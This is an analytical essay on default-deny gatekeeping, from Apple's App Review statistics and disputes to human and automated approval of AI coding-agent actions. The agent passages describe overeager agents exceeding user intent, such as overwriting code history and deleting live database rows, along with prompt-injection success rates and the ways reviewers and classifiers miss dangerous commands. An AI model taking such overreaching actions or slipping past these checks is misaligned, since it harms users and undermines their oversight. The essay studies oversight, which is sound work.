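| The same, per 100 rejections | not given | 15 | 18 |

The share of submissions rejected fell by more than a third while the number of submissions nearly doubled. These totals fit several explanations. Developers may have learned the rules, small updates may make up more of the submissions, or reviewers with less time per app may be approving more of them.

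Few of the rejections were about danger in the ordinary sense. In Apple's figures for 2025, 65% cited the performance section of its guidelines, which covers crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, while 7% cited the safety section. A submission can break several rules, and Apple counts privacy violations as legal issues. Developers can fix many of the problems cited and resubmit their apps.

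The last row of the table gives approvals per 100 rejections, which differs from the share of rejected apps that eventually get in, because Apple can reject an app several times before approving it. Fox describes in *Building for One, Part fourteen* how Apple rejected Daysome, a tablet display for people with dementia, four times in ten days in October 2026 and then approved it. If every rejected app followed that path, there would be only 25 approvals per 100 rejections, even though every app got in. The share of developers who eventually succeed may therefore be much higher than the table's 18 per 100.

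A later approval also doesn't show whether the original rejection was justified. Fox thinks all four of Apple's rejections were right and improved the app. In Wiseday's *Apple won't let me show my app*, the developer of a day planner disputes a rejection that Apple said was because most of the screenshots didn't show the app in use. He designed them to explain an idea that users found hard to grasp, and he suspects that reviewers pick their reasons from a menu. If he gives in and replaces the screenshots, his approval will look the same as Fox's in Apple's statistics.

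Appeals don't settle how many rejections are mistaken, either. AppleInsider reported that Trystan Kosmynka, who ran App Review, offered them at the 2021 trial as one way to look at mistakes. He said developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections, and Apple upheld most of those. But satisfying a mistaken reviewer often takes less work than appealing, which gives developers little reason to contest the rejection.

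Apple counts appeals against removals from the store separately, and the 1.6% success rate in 2025 is no better as a measure of mistakes. Complaints through Apple's other channels succeed more often. Under an EU regulation on fairness to business users, Apple reported 211 complaints about restricted apps and terminated accounts between July 2020 and July 2025, and it reversed 22 of those decisions, about 10%. In five of the 22, an investigation found evidence in the developer's favour. Apple reversed most of the others after the developer fixed the problem or promised to improve, so they aren't admissions of error.

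Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which another EU law requires, covers a wider mix of complaints from the first half of that year, including some about deleted user reviews and advertisements. Apple reversed its original decision in 179 (18%) of the 1,003 complaints it had decided. The three rates probably differ mostly because different people were complaining about different things, and none of them is an error rate for app review.

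Measuring the error rate would require an audit. Reviewers would judge random samples of rejected and approved submissions again, without knowing the first verdict. The false denial rate is the share of good submissions that were rejected. Suppose the audit found that 5% of the 2025 rejections were wrong and nearly all the approvals were right. That would mean about 105,000 false denials against 7 million good approvals, a rate of 1.5%. If 20% of the rejections were wrong, the rate would be 5.6%. Apple could get a rough minimum with less work by counting the builds it rejected and later approved without any change to the app or its listing.

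If the auditors only checked whether each app complied with the guidelines, they would find misapplied rules but miss bad ones, so they would also have to judge whether the app would have been safe and useful. Rejecting such an app is a false denial even if it broke a pointless rule. The FDA's 1973 claim that Americans lacked no drug "known" to be safe and effective had the same weakness as an audit that checks only compliance.

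### What review stops, and what gets through

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) sets out the benefits the company claims. Besides the sum in the title, Apple says that in 2025 it blocked 5.4 million stolen credit cards, terminated 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused 1.1 billion fake customer accounts.

Apple could do most of this, such as refusing stolen cards, without reviewing apps before release. The figures relevant to app review are the 371,000 submissions rejected as spam, copies or misleading, the 443,000 rejected for privacy violations, and the 22,000 rejected for hidden or undocumented features. Apple may also deter swindlers from submitting apps at all, but that benefit is as hard to count as the honest apps that developers never write.

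Many harmful apps still pass review. In 2025 Apple removed 90,608 apps from its store for fraud, more than half of all removals, after approving them. Nearly 59,000 apps had passed review as something like a puzzle or a calculator, then changed into something else to defraud people. Sellers of apps that make sexual images of people without their consent used the same trick, and Apple tightened its guidelines against these apps in October 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026).

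A stricter review before release wouldn't stop an app that behaves well until it has been approved. Apple deals with these apps by monitoring the store afterwards. Software looks for malware, changed functions and complaints in user reviews, and a person decides whether to remove the app. This is default-allow policing, and it provides some of the safety that people credit to the review before release.

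### When the gatekeeper also sells

Unlike the FDA, which doesn't sell medicines, Apple offers products that compete with many of the apps it reviews. It also takes a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases made inside apps. Apple may therefore have motives other than caution for some of its refusals.

A small, clear example is Apple's dispute with the software company Basecamp over Hey, an email service Basecamp launched in June 2020 at $99 a year. Apple approved the iPhone app, then rejected a bug-fix update because customers could subscribe only on Basecamp's website, where Apple earned nothing. Apple argued that its rules required an in-app way to pay, and that the app did nothing for someone who downloaded it without an account. In its letter to Basecamp, Apple also remarked that the company's apps had contributed no revenue to the App Store in eight years.

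Basecamp got its update approved by offering a free temporary email address inside the app. Holding the update back hadn't protected anyone, because the first version was already on people's phones, with its bugs. The same month, Apple announced that it would stop holding back bug fixes over guideline violations, unless the violations raised legal issues, and would let developers challenge the guidelines.

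Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, started a larger dispute two months later by switching on its own payment system inside the iPhone game. Apple removed the game from its App Store, and Epic sued. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's case but ordered Apple to let American developers link to other payment methods. Her injunction was 75 words long and didn't mention commissions, according to the Federalist Society's summary.

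Apple began to comply in January 2024 and charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a user tapping such a link. A developer who then paid a card processor about 3% saved nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. Her order, quoted in MacStories (2025), says she had come to suspect that Apple's stated reasons were a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification".

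An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but considered a permanent ban on commissions too punitive. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court would let Apple recover only the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling the links. The rate is zero for now, but Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that Apple proposed rates of 5% to 15% in August 2026, while Epic says Apple's own numbers support a rate of zero.

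The Supreme Court will hear argument on 11 January 2027 on one question, whether a judge can punish a company for breaking the spirit of an order whose text doesn't cover what the company did. Apple has a serious point about the wording, because the appeals court conceded that the injunction "does not address commissions at all" (quoted in Apple's reply brief, 2026).

Commissions and refusals impose different kinds of cost. When Apple takes $3 of a $10 purchase, the developer loses $3 and Apple gains it. Society loses only if the fee raises prices enough to put off buyers or makes an app not worth writing. When Apple refuses a good app, nobody gets its value. Critics who add the whole commission to the cost of app review count a transfer as a loss. Most of the commission isn't a cost of caution anyway, because Apple could inspect every app for malware and still let developers collect payment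 however they liked.

One way to judge a rejection is to ask whether a reviewer with no stake in the sales would have made it too. Such a reviewer would still block an app that steals passwords, but would have no reason to block Hey's bug fixes. In Apple's figures, about 14% of the 2025 rejections cited the business section, which gives only a crude estimate of how often money is the issue. That section contains the payment rules, but also rules against abusive subscriptions, which a disinterested reviewer would want too.

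It can be hard to tell whether a rule protects users or Apple's commission. Apple used to require companies that stream games from a data centre to submit each game separately, and it banned stores within apps. A reviewer with no financial stake might also want to see each game, but Apple never asked Netflix to submit each film. Nvidia and Microsoft responded by running their services in the iPhone's web browser, where Apple collected no commission.

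Both companies told the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2021) that they would have preferred native apps, which they expected to respond faster. But the court found that neither had measured the difference, and that users liked the browser versions. Nvidia's service had reached five million users across all devices by the third quarter of 2020. The denial clearly made some extra engineering work for the companies, but players may have lost little. In January 2024 Apple changed the rule to allow a single app to offer a catalogue of streamed games.

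### AI coding apps in the queue

The best-documented recent case involving AI shows the same mixture of motives. Replit makes an app in which people describe software in plain language and an AI agent writes it. Apple approved no updates to the iPhone version between January and May 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) relays the reporting on this case and on a similar app called Vibecode.

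Apple cites guideline 2.5.2, which bars apps from downloading or running code that changes what they do. Replit displayed each newly generated program inside its own app, so an approved app was running software that no reviewer had seen. Apple said it had no rule against AI coding tools as such and had stayed in contact with the developer throughout. People familiar with the talks expected approval if Replit opened the generated programs in an external browser. A rule of this kind is also Apple's main defence against an app that passes review as a calculator and then turns into a scam.

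Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's justification a lie. He denied that the app downloaded new code after approval and was willing to prove it in court, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). In his favor, *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* points out that if the practice broke a long-standing rule, Apple should have rejected the app long before. Apple also has a competing interest, since its own programming tool, Xcode, now includes AI features.

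Vibecode's case looks worse for Apple. Reviewers reportedly indicated that they would approve its update if it stopped making software for Apple devices. It is hard to see whom this condition protects, since any app built this way must still pass review before it can be sold in the App Store. The condition does protect Xcode, and it may limit the review team's workload. But the account relies on an unnamed source, and Apple may have had a technical reason that wasn't reported.

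On 15 May Masad announced that Replit had "worked things out with Apple", and the company released its first update in four months. The update brought the newest version of Replit's agent to the iPhone and let several agents work in parallel. Neither side explained what had changed (AppleInsider, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether Replit fixed a real problem or Apple dropped a mistaken objection.

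The harm is also uncertain. By March, Replit had fallen from first to third among free developer tools in the App Store, and the company partly blamed the missing updates. Four months is a long delay for a product that changes as fast as a coding agent, but customers could still use the old version in the meantime.

Another such app, Anything, fared worse. Apple removed it on 26 March under the same guideline. It returned on 3 April, and its makers celebrated with a $5,000 hackathon, but AppleInsider found that it was gone again by the following Monday. A small company can't easily plan around such quick reversals.

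These tools also add to the reviewers' workload. Mehrotra (2026), in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store*, reported in July that submissions had doubled during the year while downloads hadn't kept pace. If that rate lasted all year, 500 reviewers would have a little over three minutes per app. Apple maintains that its process has "seamlessly scaled", with AI helping reviewers spot suspicious patterns. Some developers disagree. One wrote on the Apple Developer Forums' *App Store Connect* (2026) page that his task manager update had been waiting for more than three weeks. People whose apps pass in a day rarely post about it, so complaints like his can't establish the typical delay, but they do show that some developers wait for weeks.

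### Opening a second route

If Apple's review rejects too many apps, one remedy is to let developers reach iPhones another way. Apple began allowing rival app stores in the EU in March 2024, as the Digital Markets Act required. It kept default-deny, since every app still needs its approval, whichever store offers it, but through a lighter check called notarisation. This check covers matters such as malware, fraud and whether the app works as described, and no longer depends on Apple's views on taste and business models.

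Most developers who used the new route had a reason to avoid Apple's App Store. Epic opened a store and brought *Fortnite* back to European iPhones in August 2024. AltStore PAL, a small independent marketplace, carried a pornography app in 2025 that Apple had notarised but publicly condemned. But Apple introduced new fees, including €0.50 for each first annual install beyond a million, and the commercial terms were hard to follow. The software company MacPaw closed its store, Setapp Mobile, in February 2026, citing complex and still-changing terms.

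Apple had warned that opening up would expose users to malware and fraud. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later conceded under cross-examination that it had not led to disaster in Europe, although he called the experience there compromised, MLex reported. The admission carries some weight because it went against his employer's interest. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with no check, since notarisation remained in place and the new stores were small.

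Android users have long been able to install apps from outside Google's store after clicking through warnings, so developers whom Google rejected could still distribute their apps. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would install only apps whose developers had verified their identity with Google, starting in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expanding to other countries from 2027. Google said it had found over 50 times more malware from apps that people installed from the internet than from apps in its own store.

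That comparison suggests store review does some good, though the two groups of users differ and the figures come from Google, which runs the store. The new rule applies default-deny to developers instead of apps. One identity check covers everything a developer releases, so it takes much less work than inspecting every update. It also creates problems for people who publish anonymously and for volunteer projects such as F-Droid, a catalogue of free software that builds and distributes other people's apps. After protests, Google promised in November 2025 to let experienced users install unverified apps after extra warnings, and to offer simpler accounts for students and hobbyists.

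Apple's experience gives some idea of how much an identity check can do by itself. Apple screens developers when they enrol, and in 2025 it rejected more than 138,000 enrolments as fraudulent. It also terminated 192,702 previously approved accounts for fraud.

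## What happens when agents ask for more approvals than people can review?

A gatekeeper that gets more requests than it can handle has to keep people waiting or spend less time on each request. Apple's reviewers have this problem with apps, and programmers now have it with coding agents.

Waiting times climb steeply well before a reviewer reaches full capacity. Suppose one reviewer answers requests in the order they come, the requests arrive at random, and review times vary at random too, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If λ requests arrive in an average hour, and the reviewer could decide μ of them in an hour of uninterrupted work, the average time in hours from request to answer is

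1/(μ − λ)

The table applies this to a reviewer who can decide 10 requests an hour, or one every six minutes.

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer | Average number of requests pending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |
| 10 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If a reviewer can handle 10 requests an hour, going from 8 requests an hour to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and quadruples the delay. Requests come in clumps, and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to get ahead on requests that haven't arrived yet. At 9.5 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and has very little slack for working off a backlog, and at 10 there is no slack left.

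Under default-deny, all 19 pending requests are forbidden while they wait for review, so a backlog temporarily blocks safe requests as well as dangerous ones. With default-allow, agents could proceed during the backlog, and reviewers would check their actions late.

A single agent stops at each approval prompt and sits idle until the programmer answers, so it never has more than one request waiting. With several agents, the requests pile up. In the illustrative OpenAI snapshot, 7.2% of actions needed approval. If each agent takes an action every ten seconds (an assumed rate), one agent makes about 26 requests an hour and five make about 130. Trębacz and colleagues object that a team of expert agents can't halt production every few minutes to wait for permission.

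The formula also explains why reviewers are tempted to skim. If the reviewer who gets 9.5 requests an hour spends three minutes on each instead of six, capacity doubles to 20 an hour and the average time to an answer falls by 95%, from two hours to under six minutes. Everyone notices the shorter wait at once, but a dangerous request approved by mistake may go unnoticed until it does damage.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

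Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s that found that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

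Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is likely to be worse with agents. While trying to get a job done, the user also has to check that the agent is working safely. To judge one step properly, they need to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it.

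In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how well people review permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was about. They used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran either way.

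The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
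|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, barely more than with auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5% of those it missed, or six commands. Six cases are too few to conclude much from, but they don't suggest that a person clicking through prompts is a good backup for auto mode.

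Testers also got worse during the session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of this drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later results. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low overall refusal rate, because even fresh testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

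Some of the testers may not have understood the commands, and some may not have cared. Nothing they owned was at risk, so programmers working on their own code might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous, so real users could do worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which also matters in judging a reviewer's accuracy. It was also testing its own product a week before making it the default for most subscribers. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems probably don't reverse the result, but I wouldn't assume the 13.6% holds in other settings.

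Two other sources suggest that it doesn't. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed one threat in three, doing far better than Anthropic's testers. But players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a working programmer may go weeks without seeing one.

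In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the out-of-scope actions. The sessions were short, the prompts were in plain language, and the consequences were easy to understand. The out-of-scope actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

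In a second group, a model approved eight of the routine actions by itself and passed the other ten actions, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Removing 44% of the prompts cut the time people spent by only 16%, from 142 seconds to 120, presumably because the remaining prompts were the ones that needed thought. Nobody had much time to get tired over 18 actions, so the experiment can't show what the same filtering would do over a working day.

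### Fewer questions, or better ones

Sending a reviewer more requests can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 agent actions. A program scores each action for risk, sends those above a threshold to a reviewer, and lets the others run. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore 60% reliable at the 45th request and 20% reliable from the 65th on.

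| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few requests lets dangerous actions run unseen, and sending too many wears out the reviewer, so the safest setting is somewhere in between. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, so the percentages in the table don't describe ordinary work.

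Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not that they start out perfect. If people begin by catching 17% of dangerous commands, cutting the number of prompts can at best keep them near 17%, and catching more requires prompts that people can judge.

Many current prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, because it showed a command without showing what the command would do to the user's files. (A few reports had both problems.)

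Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to plans, which describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, than to prompts for single actions. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure measures safety directly. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with careful reading. Users who reject a plan often just want a different design, and the menu option "No, keep planning" lets them say what to change. Still, the 39% suggests that many users look at the plans, since they couldn't ask for changes otherwise.

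Another way to ask less is to let people decide in advance. A third group in Yan's study set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the user is busy. Most decisions came back to the group during the simulated day, when they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. This group blocked only about 40% of overreach, the lowest of the three, yet its members felt no less in control than the others.

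Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. In effect, they have moved from default-deny to default-allow, and watch for trouble instead of answering approval requests. This removes the backlog of requests, but only protects against mistakes that a person can notice and stop in time.

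### Handing the queue to a model

An automated reviewer replaces the human reviewer but keeps the default-deny rule. It doesn't get tired, and a company can run enough copies to keep up with the requests. Each check still takes some computing and adds a short delay.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to argue for its actions. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a one-word verdict. If it flags an action, the model checks it again, more slowly, reasoning about the case before deciding. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how the filter performs alone and how adding the second check produces the 0.4% and 17% mentioned earlier.

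| | Harmless actions refused | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the filter would stop 850 and the slower check would release about 810 of them, leaving 40 false denials. The slower check reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the filter let through, and it adds a miss whenever it releases an action it should have held. It distinguishes harmless actions from overeager ones fairly well, releasing about 95% of the flagged harmless actions and about 11% of the flagged overeager ones. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a reviewer that refused one harmless action in twelve would interrupt the agent constantly.

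The 17% comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore contains no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes submitted for merging), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Another person reviewing the request might make the same mistake, but the user knows what they meant, so asking them can help avoid this kind of error if they read the question.

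The classifier has improved since March. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which wrote synthetic attacks and held some back for a later test. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% isn't comparable with the 17% for agents that were merely overeager.

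OpenAI's automated reviewer checks only the actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, it approved all but seven of the 720 such actions. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At these rates, the imaginary agent that takes an action every ten seconds would interrupt its user once every nine hours, compared with 26 times an hour if the user had to review every such action.

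The OpenAI reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in real traffic that users had also approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, since the evidence on how people answer prompts gives little reason for confidence that the users were right. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. That figure can't be ranked against Anthropic's, because each company built its own tests and sets its own definition of what needs review.

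Both companies warn against relying on these systems as a guarantee. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous instructions and found many more misses than Anthropic had.

### What a denial costs when the agent can try again

The damage from a false denial depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block, so the user may not need to do anything.

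Wrong refusals do much less damage when the agent can retry. Suppose a long task involves 200 harmless actions that need review, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of them, independently of each other. If every refusal ended the task, only 45% of such tasks would finish (0.996²⁰⁰). If each refusal led to one retry instead, the average task would need 0.8 retries, which is a minor nuisance.

An agent can often retry a rejected action in seconds, while resubmitting an app can take days and repeating a failed drug trial may take years. A strict reviewer is therefore much easier to tolerate for single actions than for apps or medicines.

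Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, but it fails to find one after a sizeable share. The alternative may also be slower or worse than the action it replaces, and neither company reports how much worse. Sometimes a harmless action has no good substitute, such as when the task is to delete a particular database.

False denials also tend to come in clusters, which the calculation above leaves out. A reviewer that hasn't been told a company's internal server is trustworthy will refuse the first upload and probably the next. Claude Code therefore goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which an administrator can supply. The limit also guards against an agent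 that keeps trying to get something it shouldn't have.

An unattended agent can't fall back on the user for approval. In March, Anthropic's design ended the session at that point. According to the current documentation, the agent instead continues without the blocked action, so an overnight job may now deliver part of its work rather than none.

### Does automated review work in everyday use?

Tests with planted commands can't show whether automated review reduces harm in practice, so Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session that Anthropic took from those its safety systems had flagged, using only data from customers who had agreed to share it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those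 in auto mode.

This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

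Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains hostile instructions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

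A count of denials can mislead because it includes false denials as well as correct ones. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic calls evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". At a false denial rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false denial, so Gusto's figure could arise even if no action was dangerous. Only checking the blocked actions would show whether the denials were correct.

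Anthropic says that auto mode users at companies that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. An increase is plausible, since less waiting should raise output. But people who switch to auto mode early are probably keener users of agents and may already have been producing more. An agent can also split the same work into more pull requests. A trial that assigned auto mode at random would separate these effects, but Anthropic hasn't reported one.

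Most of this evidence comes from companies measuring their own products. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepted in August that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He also noted that auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment. Someone checking one important change is in a different position from someone answering a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic's study did not test this advice by comparing automated review with review by an expert who has time to think.

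The team that builds Claude Code applies similar reasoning to finished code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes human time as the scarce resource. Once automated reviews were thorough enough, the team began looking for the least human review it could do without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. Tracking those counts helps the team find out how much human review it can drop. But the counts only include mistakes that come to light, so they may never include a quiet leak of customer data, though a bug that crashes a service will show up within days.

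## Why do people work around denials, and do exceptions help?

A programmer tired of permission prompts can approve them without reading them or stop them from appearing. Office workers had similar choices about passwords, encryption and file access long before AI agents, and researchers have interviewed them about what they did and why.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees described weighing the drawbacks and benefits for themselves and, as they saw it, for the company. The researchers argue that each person will put only a limited amount of effort into security, and they call this limit the compliance budget. People follow the rules until the total effort exceeds the limit, then start skipping some, including rules that take little effort on their own.

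In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse counts mental work, delays, and having to restart a task after an interruption as part of the effort, along with the time spent. She says the effort people perceive matters more than the effort a researcher could measure, and that it builds up from one security task to the next. In one of her examples, logging in takes 30 minutes a day.

Suppose a programmer will put up with 30 minutes of security chores a day, and logging in takes 20 of them. The other ten minutes are enough for 20 permission prompts at 30 seconds each. An agent that asks 26 times an hour, like the imaginary one in the last section, would reach that limit in about 46 minutes. The prompt's designer may think a 30-second task is trivial, because someone else is responsible for the 20 minutes of logging in.

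Those figures are invented, and 17 interviews can't show how large anyone's budget is. People probably don't stop complying at a sharp threshold. But the idea usefully predicts that a new rule from one team can reduce compliance with another team's rules.

Some people respond to burdensome security by giving up the work. Sasse's list of longer-term effects includes staff who no longer answer email from home, don't take a company laptop, avoid working with outsiders, or leave the organisation. A security team that counts only violations would miss all of these effects, because none of them breaks a rule.

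### Staff who write their own rules

People who break a security rule often still care about security. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) uses that term for the practices employees devise when they think they can't follow official policy but still want to protect the company's information.

The study covered one multinational company with staff in the US and Britain. An invitation went out in the company newsletter, the first 120 people to reply got an interview slot, and the analysis covers 118 of them. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and participants received the equivalent of $40. The head of security promised that nobody would be identified. The interviewers asked about people's experience of the security policies and didn't press them about violations.

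All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 took active steps to protect it. Many of them also described trouble with the official rules. (One person can appear in several rows.)

| What the employee reported | Number of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their main task | 47 |
| They used an unofficial practice after security blocked them | 43 |
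| Slow IT support led them to find their own solution | 38 |
| They had too many passwords to remember | 37 |
| They lacked timely access to information they needed | 28 |

These counts are better evidence of what people's motives are than of how common each one is. The participants were volunteers, and anyone who didn't mention a problem counts as not having it. People explaining to a researcher why they broke a rule also have some reason to blame the rule. Still, the complaints are specific, and *Comply or die is dead*, which analyzed interviews with 126 employees about why they didn't comply, also identified a conflict between security and productive work.

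Kirlappos and colleagues describe three reasons from their earlier research why employees work around rules. Some don't know the rule or the risk, some find that complying takes too much effort, and some can't comply because the official mechanism doesn't work for their task. Training can help the first group, but it demands more of the second group's limited effort and does nothing for the third.

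The employees' own practices protect against the dangers they understand, which may not be the ones that matter. For example, someone who deletes a confidential file from an unencrypted memory stick may feel safe, unaware that deleted files are often recoverable. Managers may not correct such mistakes. The three managers in the study had received no security training, and one based his instructions to his team on his own beliefs. Frequent violations also make attacks harder to detect, because their signs get lost among many harmless irregularities.

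### How many agent users turn the checks off?

A coding agent's settings show some of what people did, while interviews depend on what they admit. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run any matching shell command (a text instruction to the computer) without asking.

Few of these rules were narrow. By Anthropic's count, 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command starting with the name of a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these figures and the 49.5% of users with a rule are all shares of active users, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything (48 of 49.5). The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

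Two other figures are easier to misread. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That group includes people who always work with no checks, but also people who only made a limited and fairly sensible exception, such as permanently approving `npm test`. The 25% figure for work that began with checks off is a share of interactive sessions, not users, so one heavy user can count hundreds of times. None of these numbers measures how often something went wrong as a result.

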